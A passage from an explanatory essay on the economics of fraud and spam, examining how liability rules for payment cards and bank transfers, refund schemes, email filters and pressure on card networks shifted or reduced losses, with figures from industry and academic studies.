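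Private contracts can also correct an externality without any new law. The victims of the 25 percent firm, for example, could offer it 20 million a year to raise its protection to 32 million. The firm would end up about 7 million better off, and the victims 25 million. This is the idea behind the Coase theorem, that people will bargain to an efficient result if their rights are clear and bargaining costs little. When there are too many people to bargain with, a business may be able to do it for them. Dourado cites harbour owners in seventeenth-century Britain, who could profit from building a lighthouse because it brought them more ships and thus more fees. In Cooper and Zywicki's similar account of card networks, the network takes the harbour owner's place.

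Such bargains can fail even when the parties are few and well advised. Banks hired companies to find and remove phishing sites, but these companies didn't share their lists with one another, for competitive reasons. Moore and Anderson report that up to 40 percent of phishing sites were known to others but not to the company responsible for removing them. By one estimate, this put at least $330 million a year at risk for 120 banks served by two of the companies. If banks with lawyers and existing contracts didn't arrange a simple exchange of lists, the owners of a million webcams are unlikely to reach an agreement with everyone they might harm.

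Regulators also make mistakes. Dourado notes that they may not know who could prevent a harm most cheaply, and that this party has little reason to volunteer. Many American states require organisations to tell people when their data has leaked, unless it was encrypted. Moore and Anderson describe a study of hospitals by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, which found that encryption did not reduce data loss and seemed to make employees more careless. Anderson expected businesses and governments to create two new perverse incentives for every one that regulators removed. Healey and colleagues concede that the research on market failures in security is mostly anecdotal, and that regulation may already have gone too far in some industries.

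Some losses would continue even with perfect incentives. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1 percent of the total, so the defender has probably missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson gives 10 percent, but his figures imply 1 percent.) Making someone else pay would not change those odds unless it led somebody to write a program with far fewer bugs.

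### How to tell the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict that firms will tolerate losses, and the same history can often support either. Schneier says that Multics, an older and more secure operating system, lost out because the market didn't reward security. Someone who thinks the market works well could reply that it gave customers the convenience they wanted more than security.

A better test is to make the firm pay for the whole loss. If its choice was already the right one for everyone, this would only move money from one party to another. If bad incentives led it to accept the loss, the total cost should fall. In the table, the total cost falls from 84.5 million to 52 million when the firm's share of the loss rises from a quarter to all of it.

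The total has to include spending on protection, inconvenience to honest customers, and any losses that move elsewhere. It can rise even when fraud falls, because the protection may cost more than it saves.

Laws that require firms to disclose data breaches provide some evidence, because they make a leak more expensive for the firm responsible. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states that adopted such laws at different times, and found that identity fraud fell by an average of 6.1 percent after adoption. Moore and Anderson suggest that the effect was small because criminals have many other ways to steal personal information. The fall may have come from changes in customers' behaviour rather than firms', since people who hear about a leak can watch their accounts. The study also leaves out what firms and customers spent in response, so it doesn't show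 that the total cost fell.

A failure to reduce the total would also be hard to interpret. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Rainer Böhme and Moore in which a firm bears all its own losses but doesn't know which of its weak points attackers will try first. Such a firm can rationally wait for an attack and then fix whatever failed. It would look negligent, but making it pay more wouldn't help it work out which weak point to protect first.

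Insurance creates another difficulty, because a firm that is liable for everything but pays a fixed premium for full cover saves nothing by preventing a loss. In the model, its share *a* is effectively zero, whatever its legal liability. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) found that most insurers price cover against cyberattacks by a company's revenue and industry, and predicts that they will treat AI developers the same way. One reason, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is that insurers can't see whether customers really have the controls they claim. A fair test therefore has to check how much the firm itself would save by spending another dollar on protection.

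## Payment cards: whether moving liability reduces fraud or relocates it

Payment cards are a good test of the two explanations because lawmakers and card networks have moved fraud losses from one party to another several times.

### The size of the loss

Card fraud cost banks and merchants $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, down 1.2 percent from 2023, according to the trade newsletter Nilson Report (*Issue 1298*, 2025). Card purchases and cash withdrawals grew slightly, to $51.92 trillion (Nilson Report, *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide*, 2025). Fraud losses therefore fell from 6.6 cents per $100 in 2023 to 6.4 cents in 2024.

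The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* forecast that the rate would fall again in 2025, and some national figures did fall. Fraud in Australia fell from 77.6 to 71.8 cents per $1,000 spent in the 2025 financial year, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. Payment Expert (2026) reported that British losses to unauthorised fraud, most of it on cards, fell 5 percent to £703.4 million in 2025, even though the number of cases rose.

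The United States accounted for nearly 42 percent of the worldwide loss in 2024, or about $14 billion. American merchants pay far more in card fees. Press reports collected in the Nilson Report's *Nilson in the news* put processing fees at $172.05 billion in 2023, on purchases of $11.24 trillion, and "swipe fees" at a record $198.25 billion in 2025. The 2023 fees were about $1.53 per $100 of purchases, while fraud in the United States costs roughly 12 cents per $100.

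These figures help explain who resists extra checks. Suppose a new check would halve American fraud, saving 6 cents per $100, but would drive away one purchase in a hundred. The card industry would lose about 1.5 cents in fees. A shop with a 20 percent profit margin would lose 20 cents, so it would rather put up with the fraud.

Nilson's total covers the losses of banks and merchants, so it leaves out losses that cardholders bear. It also leaves out money that fraudsters trick people into sending from their bank accounts. A loss can therefore disappear from the total just by moving to a customer.

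### Cash machines in Britain and America

The best-known evidence that liability affects fraud comes from the early decades of cash machines, when Anderson noticed that British banks spent more on security than American banks but had more fraud. The two countries had opposite rules for disputed withdrawals. An American bank had to refund a customer unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible.

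Suppose a dishonest employee finds a way to copy cards, and a customer complains that $200 is missing. An American bank that has to refund the $200 has a reason to find out what happened. A British bank could tell the customer that a relative must have borrowed the card, and the employee could carry on. Anderson and Moore write that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. This carelessness eventually led to widespread fraud.

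This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it compares a few countries that also differed in their courts, banks and criminals. Fraud could also drive spending, since a bank that suffers more fraud will probably spend more on security. But a bank that dismisses complaints will record fewer frauds than occurred, so the true gap between Britain and America may have been even larger. The comparison is little help in estimating how much fraud a change in liability would prevent, but it shows that a bank's security budget is a poor measure of its customers' safety.

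### How a liability rule got chip cards adopted

The data on a magnetic stripe never changes, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied code useless. But the chip only helps if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it.

Suppose that upgrading costs the issuing bank and the merchant 3 each, and that each gains 5 if both upgrade. (The numbers are invented, as in the earlier games.) Each cell of the table shows the bank's result, then the merchant's, compared with neither upgrading.

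| Who upgrades | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the bank | −3, 0 | 1, −4 |
| Only the merchant | 0, −3 | 0, −3 |
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Before the rule, either party would lose 3 by upgrading alone, so neither wanted to go first. Each would have been willing to upgrade if it had been sure the other would too. This makes the problem easier than the 3D Secure game, in which a shop did better by holding out even when it knew its rival would adopt.

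Until October 2015, the issuing bank usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit card in an American shop. The card networks then changed their rules so that the merchant would bear it if the bank had issued a chip card and the merchant had no chip terminal. In the example, a bank that upgrades alone now spends 3 and avoids a counterfeit loss of 4, so it gains 1. If the merchant upgrades too, the bank gains 2. The bank should therefore upgrade whatever the merchant does. The merchant can work this out and will upgrade too, because it would then gain 2 instead of losing 4.

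If both upgrade, nobody pays the 4. The rule works as a threat, and in the example it reduces fraud without moving any loss.

The threat of liability is weaker where fraud is rare. A café whose only gain from a chip terminal would be avoiding counterfeit losses of 1 will keep its old terminal rather than spend 3 on a new one, so the loss of 1 moves from the bank to the café. A single owner of the bank and the café wouldn't buy the terminal either. The same rule can therefore reduce fraud at an electronics shop but only shift the loss at a café.

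The card networks moved liability through their contracts, without a new law, which supports Cooper and Zywicki's view that a network can solve coordination problems for its members. This doesn't show that the networks weighed everyone's costs equally. They could have asked the banks to pay for the terminals, but they pressured merchants, who had not been paying for most counterfeit fraud in shops.

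### Counterfeiting fell and online fraud rose

Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87 percent from its September 2015 level at American merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals. This figure leaves out merchants that hadn't upgraded, where thieves could still use a copied magnetic stripe. But the Federal Reserve's payments study found that in-person card fraud across all merchants also fell, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016.

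Over the same year, remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. This $1.17 billion increase was larger than the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud, so total fraud rose. Some thieves probably moved online when counterfeiting got harder, as they seem to have done in Britain, France and Canada. But online shopping was also growing quickly, and remote fraud would have risen somewhat even without chip cards, so one year's totals aren't enough to separate the two causes.

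The move online also shifted losses from banks to merchants. Even if thieves had stolen the same amount as before, merchants would have paid more of it.

### Two proofs of identity

European lawmakers tried to protect online payments directly by requiring *strong customer authentication*, in which a customer gives two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. For online payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and the recipient, so a thief can't use it for a different payment.

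Banks may skip the check when, for instance, a payment is small or their software rates it as low-risk. A payment firm that uses one of these exemptions is liable for any unauthorised payment. This is sensible because the firm that decides whether to bother the customer also pays if it decides wrongly.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), covers the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud took 3.3 cents of every €100 spent on the area's cards in 2024, about half of Nilson's worldwide rate. The card fraud rate was about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than for domestic payments. The EBA (2025) presented this gap as confirmation that requiring strong authentication works.

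The figure of 17 almost certainly exaggerates the effect of the missing check, because it compares payments to distant countries with payments at home, and these differ in many other ways. Even when customers did give two proofs, payments to recipients outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates than payments within it.

Comparing payments with and without the check in the same area is fairer. Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. For recipients outside the area, the rate was three times as high by value. These comparisons are still imperfect, because banks choose which payments to exempt. Among credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts, those that passed the check had higher fraud rates. The EBA and ECB reasonably explain that banks tend to use the check on larger and riskier transfers. Full European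 data also begin only in 2022, after the requirement took effect, so they can't show what fraud was like before it.

Thieves do seem to look for payments that escape the check. Remote payments made up 28 percent of European card spending in 2024 but 83 percent of card fraud. Fraud rates on unchecked remote payments ranged from 1 cent to 17 cents per €100, depending on the reason for skipping the check, compared with 9.1 cents for all remote card payments. Firms classed 26 percent of the unchecked remote payments as outside the rule's scope, which the EBA and ECB thought needed further investigation.

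European card fraud is measured in two ways, which can make news accounts confusing. The value of fraudulent card payments rose 4 percent in 2024, while the card losses that firms booked rose 29 percent, to €1.329 billion. The two can differ because firms may book a loss long after the payment and may recover some of the money first. Across all types of payment, booked losses grew faster than fraud, and the EBA and ECB suspect that firms had become less successful at recovering stolen funds.

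### Tricking the payer

A thief who can't pass a security check may be able to persuade the customer to pass it. For example, a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department and says that criminals are about to empty the customer's account. The customer hurriedly enters a password and a code to move €5,000 to a "safe" account, which belongs to the thief. Both proofs of identity are genuine, and the code matches the payment's amount and recipient.

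Fraud that tricked the payer made up 74 percent of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the EEA in 2024, up from 65 percent in 2023. The total value of fraudulent credit transfers rose 24 percent that year, to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that losses from tricked payers rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other credit transfer fraud fell slightly. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155, compared with €76 for a fraudulent card payment.

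Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses on credit transfers in 2024 but only 38 percent of those on cards. The EBA and ECB suggest that some banks treat every transfer that passes strong authentication as authorised by the customer, and then refuse a refund. If so, a measure that protects customers from thieves also weakens their claim to a refund when a thief gets round it. The British cash machines had a similar effect, because banks' confidence in the technology made customers' complaints less believable.

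EU law distinguishes between payments a thief makes and payments a thief tricks the customer into making, though the two may feel the same to the victim. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a case in which a Polish woman was selling something online and a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to transfer about €700. On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that a bank must refund such a payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, but may try to recover the money from the customer afterwards. The bank can refuse only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and tells the authorities why. The ruling covers only unauthorised payments, so if the thief had persuaded her to send the €700 herself, a bank could have argued that she authorised it.

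### Britain makes banks refund tricked payers

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers, up to £85,000 per claim, when fraudsters trick them into sending a domestic bank transfer. The industry calls this type of fraud *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud. The sending and receiving firms split the refund equally. A firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims from customers who took too little care.

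Making the receiving firm pay half was the biggest change. Stolen money usually goes first to a money mule's account, and Moore and Anderson found that banks had done little about the websites that recruited mules. Before the change, a bank that opened an account for a mule lost nothing when another bank's customer paid into it.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned, examined the first year of mandatory refunds for victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. The monthly value of the scams was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 to 35,000 a month, although small scams increased again in spring and summer 2025. Victims got back 65 percent of their losses, up from 54 percent.

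The evaluation comes close to the test proposed earlier, because it counts the cost of prevention as well as the fall in fraud. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rule. Subtracting this from £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation excludes the inconvenience of some payments becoming slower or more awkward, though Frontier found limited evidence that this caused serious harm.

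Frontier's figures also suggest why firms had not done more on their own. Of the £73 million fall in fraud, £34 million would have been customers' loss under the old arrangements, so firms would have spent at least £44 million to save themselves £39 million. The spending was worthwhile only if customers' savings are counted too. The comparison is rough, because some of the £44 million paid for handling claims under the new rule. This is the same pattern as in the worked example, where a firm that bore only part of the loss spent too little on preventing it.

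Firms' total spending on refunds hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. The higher refund rate was worth £39 million a year to victims, but this was a transfer from firms and doesn't count towards the net benefit.

The evaluation's claim about cause is its weakest part, because the rule applied to every firm at the same time and Frontier had no comparison group. It relied on interviews, surveys and the finding that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst. That pattern is consistent with the rule working, but firms that had an unusually bad year in 2023 would probably have improved anyway. Frontier also thinks some fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. But it expects that scams would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the true benefit is larger.

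The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the policy, which is more than Frontier's evidence can support. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, replied that refunds are "not stopping fraud" and that authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 19 percent in 2025.

Both figures can be right because Frontier counted scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counts them by the date a firm closes the claim. If someone put money into a fake investment in early 2024 and didn't notice until 2025, Frontier would count the loss before the rule began and UK Finance would count it after. Frontier found that the two sets of data agreed when it used claim dates and left out investment scams. But counting by payment date must miss recent scams that victims have not yet discovered.

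More recent figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of 2026 rose 22 percent from a year earlier to £316 million, and cases rose 25 percent. About 69 percent of the cases were purchase scams, in which buyers pay for goods that never arrive. They usually notice quickly, so late discovery can't easily explain the rise in cases. The rule itself may be part of the cause, since victims have more reason to report a small loss if they expect a refund. UK Finance's data also include business and international payments that the rule doesn't cover.

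### Whether refunds make customers careless

Critics of the rule worried that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. Frontier found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected the level of fraud. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer had been too careless, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They refunded 88 percent of the money lost in scams that the rule covers.

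This is reassuring but not conclusive, because only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they don't know about. Even customers who do know have reasons to be careful, since they may lose £100 and will have an unpleasant few days.

The rule also leaves out some of the companies best placed to prevent scams. Business Quarter reports that 58 percent of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16 percent on telecommunications networks. Each category accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for the communications regulator to hold social media companies accountable for fraud on their platforms. Banks have an interest in making others pay, but the argument is reasonable. Removing one fraudulent advertisement may prevent hundreds of scams that banks would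 otherwise have to catch one payment at a time.

### The EU's narrower rule

The EU is close to adopting its own refund rule. Member states' governments approved the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The refund rule would take effect 21 months after the regulation enters into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026), so banks won't owe these refunds before the second half of 2028.

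Under the new rule, a bank must refund a consumer in full if a fraudster posed as the bank, using a phone number, email address or other channel that appeared to belong to it. The consumer has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it can refuse only if it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer.

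The British rule doesn't depend on whom the fraudster pretends to be, but the EU rule does. Under the EU rule, a customer who sends €5,000 to somebody posing as the bank will get it back, but a customer who sends it to somebody posing as a police officer will have no claim under this rule. The fraudster keeps the money either way, but banks will have more reason to block fake bank calls than fake police calls. Fake police calls may therefore become easier to get away with, and some fraudsters will probably switch to stories that the rule doesn't cover.

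Other parts of the regulation could help with both. Banks will have to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before any credit transfer, as euro area banks have done for euro transfers since October 2025. When a customer raises a spending limit by phone or app, the change will be delayed four hours by default, so a fraudster can't talk somebody into raising the limit and emptying the account in one call. Telephone and internet companies will have to act against impersonation on their networks. Payment firms will also be liable if they fail to use some of the required tools, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported.

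### What fell and what changed place

Counterfeit card fraud fell. Chips made copied cards much less useful, and the liability rule gave banks and merchants a reason to adopt them. A rise in remote fraud offset part of the benefit, but nobody has shown how much of that rise came from thieves who would otherwise have copied cards.

Fraud may now be shifting in a similar way, from cards to tricking people into sending money. In Britain, unauthorised losses fell by about £37 million in 2025, while losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by about £92 million. In the EEA, card fraud grew by roughly €50 million in 2024 and fraudulent credit transfers by nearly €500 million. Criminals may be moving from one to the other, but scams also have separate causes, such as social media and faster payments.

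Customers are worse off after this change even if total losses stay the same, because they bear a much larger share of transfer losses than of card losses. They bore about €2.5 billion of the €3.8 billion in fraud losses that firms recorded across all payment types in the EEA in 2024. Britain's refund rule has moved some transfer losses back to firms and probably reduced fraud, at least in its first year. It worked best among the firms receiving the transfers, which had previously had little reason to act but could do something about the accounts thieves were using.

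## Spam: who bears the cost and where pressure worked

Card fraud usually leaves somebody with a loss worth disputing, but a spam email takes only a few seconds to delete, and recipients can't charge the spammer for that time. Because spam reaches hundreds of millions of people every day, the total time lost may be large even though no recipient has much reason to act.

### How 28 sales can pay for 350 million emails

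In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues interfered with a real spam operation to measure how often people buy from spam. The emails came from Storm, a *botnet*, or network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm passed orders to its machines through other infected machines. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the web links in the orders that passed through. The botnet sent its spam as usual, but anyone who clicked a changed link reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. The researchers counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page and collected no card details.

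In 26 days, the botnet tried to send 347.6 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 sales, all but one for male-enhancement products. That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails the botnet tried to send. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88.

A million emails therefore earned about $7.86. A spammer working for the pharmacy on commission would have kept roughly half of that, so the campaign could make money only if sending them cost less than about $4. Spam services reportedly charged nearly $80 to send that many. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners were running the campaign themselves and paying for little more than a few programmers. They estimated they had seen about 1.5 percent of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at about $9,500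 per active day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran every day.

These figures are rough, since chance alone could easily have produced 20 or 40 sales. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their response rate to other campaigns.

### A hundred dollars of cost for every dollar earned

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at about $200 million, so society loses roughly $100 for every dollar that spam brings in.

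Most of the cost is users' time. The estimate assumes that about 1.08 billion spam emails a day get past filters, that each takes 5 seconds to deal with, and that an hour is worth $25. Each email then costs about 3.5 cents, or $14 billion a year in total. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans adds $6.5 billion for servers and filtering, a figure he calls a guess.

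The 5 seconds may be the weakest input. Gans asked around and thought 1 second was more realistic, which would cut the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion, the total to $9.3 billion, and the ratio to about 46 to 1. The number of emails is also doubtful. The campaign site Stop Junk Mail (2012) objected that the estimate treats all 90 billion spam emails sent each day as if they went to Americans. If many went elsewhere, the American cost is lower.

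Stop Junk Mail also calculated that the average American user would lose 22 seconds a day, worth 15 cents, and called it ludicrous to assume that people would otherwise have spent those seconds productively. That objection is partly right, because a moment's annoyance is not the same as lost wages. But Herley's argument that users are right to ignore security advice also depends on adding up small amounts of unpaid time. If a minute a day spent on security advice counts as a cost, so should 22 seconds a day spent deleting spam.

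The ratio also leaves out any benefit to the people who buy. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is demand for receiving spam, at least the honest commercial kind. Rao and Reiley's inputs imply that about 1.2 percent of spam gets past filters. If that was true of the Storm campaign, it put spam in some 150,000 inboxes for each sale of about $98. That used up about $5,200 of other people's time per sale, or $1,000 if each message took one second. The benefit to each buyer would have to be that large to offset the lost time, and few customers can have valued the pills that highly.

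Someone who owned both the spam business and all the inboxes would close the business at once. By the test used earlier, this makes spam an externality, at least if somebody can stop it for less than the damage it does. The ratio of that damage to spammers' earnings doesn't show whether anyone can. Paying every spammer to quit would cost only about 1 percent of the damage, but the payments would attract new spammers.

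### How filters made spam bearable

Rao and Reiley estimated that without filters, users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They don't take the figure literally, because most people would give up on email first. Gans therefore sees the money spent on fighting spam as the price of a system in which any stranger can write to anyone, and wonders whether a more closed system might be better.

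Email providers have good reason to pay this price. Email users notice quickly when their inboxes fill with junk and can switch providers, whereas people who buy software can't easily judge how secure it is. Larger providers also have an advantage, because they can block a message for millions of users after a few report it as spam. According to Digitopoly, good filters and this advantage of scale helped Google, Microsoft and Yahoo win their large market shares. Security firms earn money from fighting spam and would lose business if it ended.

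Filters were already effective in 2008. Kanich and colleagues had the Storm botnet also send its pharmacy spam to test accounts, and fewer than one message in 10,000 reached a Gmail inbox, while none reached a Hotmail inbox. Campaign Refinery's *Email Security Updates for 2026 to Prevent Yahoo and Gmail Spam* repeats Gmail's claim that it stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware and blocks close to 15 billion emails a day. Even at that rate, as many as 15 million a day could get through, and Google can't count the spam it fails to recognise.

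But a filter protects only the provider's own users, and a spammer whose messages get through half as often can send twice as many. Kanich and colleagues write that filtering drove spammers to send more messages, and to build botnets once providers began blocking known senders. Filtering therefore moved much of the cost of spam rather than removing it. Rao and Reiley, quoted in Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012), write that mail servers need more than five times the capacity they would need without spam. They also mention important messages that people miss because they went to the junk folder.

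The remaining harm falls unevenly. Many small email domains in the Storm study seemed to have no effective filtering. People in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria responded to the spam at the highest rates and Americans at the lowest, which Kanich and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in filtering and in what users know about spam. The botnet also sent fake postcards and April Fool messages that tried to infect the recipient's computer. About one in 230,000 of these got somebody to run the program (the study used a harmless substitute), a far higher rate than for the pharmacy. The researchers estimated that Storm could gain 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day this way, all of which could then send more spam.

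AI changes these sums more for fraud than for advertising. Suppose a language model can write a separate email to each recipient for a hundredth of a cent. A million emails would cost $100, far more than the $7.86 that the pharmacy campaign earned from them, so this spammer should keep using a template. But a fraudster who tricks one person into sending $2,000 could pay for 20 million such emails. Filters that look for repeated wording would also catch fewer individually written messages, though Storm's templates already varied the text. Checks on who sent a message don't depend on its wording, so they should hold up better.

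### Three banks behind most of the sales

Filters target the email, but a spammer selling pills also needs a website, a way to take payment and a supplier. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced all three. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, identified the businesses behind the linked shops, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software.

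One email, for example, offered Viagra. It came from an infected computer in the Grum botnet and linked to a website hosted in Brazil, under a domain name registered in Russia. The payment page was hosted in Turkey. The money went to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

A *chokepoint* is a service that many attackers depend on and few firms supply, so pressure on it raises costs for all of them. Domain registration was not one, though it and several other services first appeared to be. One company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domain names that the spam advertised. But sellers could buy a new name for under a dollar, and there were roughly 900 accredited registrars, so cutting off NauNet's customers would not have delayed them for long.

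Banks were much harder to replace. Levchenko and colleagues found that just three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in their study. Few banks would knowingly take such customers, and a seller that lost its account might wait weeks for a new one and had to pay set-up fees again.

### What happened when card networks acted

By late 2011 some owners of well-known brands were using this weakness. An investigator for a software company would buy a counterfeit copy of its program and use the payment to identify the seller's bank. The company would then complain to the card network, which would tell the bank to deal with the seller or face fines. Visa had also tightened its rules that June, classing online pharmacies as high-risk and increasing its fines.

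For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues placed orders with 40 groups of sellers, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Sellers also abandon accounts for other reasons, so the table compares what happened after accounts closed following a complaint with what happened after they closed without one.

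| After the account closed | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller stayed at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller moved to another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful orders | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints usually forced drug sellers to change banks but didn't put them out of business. Changing banks was still expensive. Banks often held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit this money, sometimes more than $1 million.

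Software sellers did much worse. One large software company had complained about all of them and each new account they opened, so any bank that took them on could expect trouble. In November 2011, one seller told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, somebody reported that all the programs had closed.

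The table covers only 16 software accounts with complaints, and some orders may have failed because the seller spotted an undercover buyer. But the forum messages support the same conclusion. The method may also work beyond counterfeit goods. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that pressure on payments could limit services that knock websites offline for a fee.

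### How the sellers responded

The surviving sellers tried to keep investigators out. Some drug sellers telephoned new customers to check their orders, and others asked for a driving licence or a prescription. Like honest shops that run fraud checks, they lost genuine orders as a result. After one seller began demanding photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

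Other sellers took advantage of the complaint rules. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits, so two software sellers removed the complaining company's programs and kept selling everyone else's. Their banks kept them as customers. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil, to avoid trademark complaints.

Sellers also disguised their payments. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the drug sales that McCoy and colleagues observed carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70 percent carried a code for something else, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Others tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently with little success. These tricks kept some sellers in business, but banks quickly closed the disguised accounts they discovered.

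McCoy and colleagues measured bank accounts rather than emails, so their study doesn't show how much spam the complaints prevented.

### An American law and Google's rules

Congress had tried a more direct approach in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. The act allows companies to send unsolicited commercial email if they identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and stop within ten business days when a recipient asks. This gave legitimate companies clear rules, but spammers using botnets were already hiding from the authorities and had little reason to comply. By 2008, according to an industry estimate that Kanich and colleagues cite, spammers were sending over 120 billion messages a day. The act did not end the business, though nobody knows how many messages spammers would have sent without it.

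Google and Yahoo started enforcing stricter rules for email senders in February 2024. Google's rules, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must prove that their mail comes from the domain it names, using a published list of approved servers and a digital signature. Marketing emails need a one-click unsubscribe link, and Google recommends acting on requests within 48 hours. Senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. The email company Mailgun describes similar requirements at Yahoo.

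Google enforces some of these rules much more strictly than others. It may reject mail that fails the identity checks or send it to the spam folder, and it stepped up rejections in November 2025. A sender who omits the unsubscribe link only loses the right to ask Google for help with delivery problems. A sender with a high spam rate also loses that right, and its messages are less likely to reach the inbox.

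An earlier requirement for some form of authentication cut the unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received by 75 percent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that unauthenticated messages fell a further 65 percent under the 2024 rules, a drop of 265 billion that year.

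These are Google's own figures, and they count unauthenticated messages rather than spam. Some of those messages were legitimate newsletters from companies that had set up their systems badly, and a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it correctly. The rules still help, because Google can hold an authenticated domain responsible for what it sends, and spammers find it harder to impersonate a bank.

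### When a few firms can change the outcome

Before the complaints, a bank that turned away a spam-advertised pharmacy would have lost the fees, and the pharmacy would have looked for another bank. High-risk sellers might pay 10 percent or more of their revenue in fees, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent. The threat of fines made it worthwhile for each bank to refuse these pharmacies, whatever other banks did, much as the liability rule made it worthwhile for each shop to install chip terminals.

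Google changed the incentives of legitimate senders in a similar way. A company gained little by authenticating its mail while providers still accepted unauthenticated mail from everyone else. Once Gmail started rejecting unauthenticated mail, each company had a reason to authenticate, whatever its competitors did.

In both cases a few firms could refuse a service that senders or sellers needed, without having to find and prosecute anyone. The law still mattered, because the complaints relied on trademark rights, and the White House had helped negotiate the arrangements for handling them. The pressure also depended on someone with enough at stake to keep complaining, such as a software company that was losing sales to counterfeiters and would pay for undercover purchases month after month. A recipient losing 15 cents a day would not do that. The banks' response to the two sellers that removed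 the complaining company's products suggests that this pressure protected brands more reliably than it protected people from spam.

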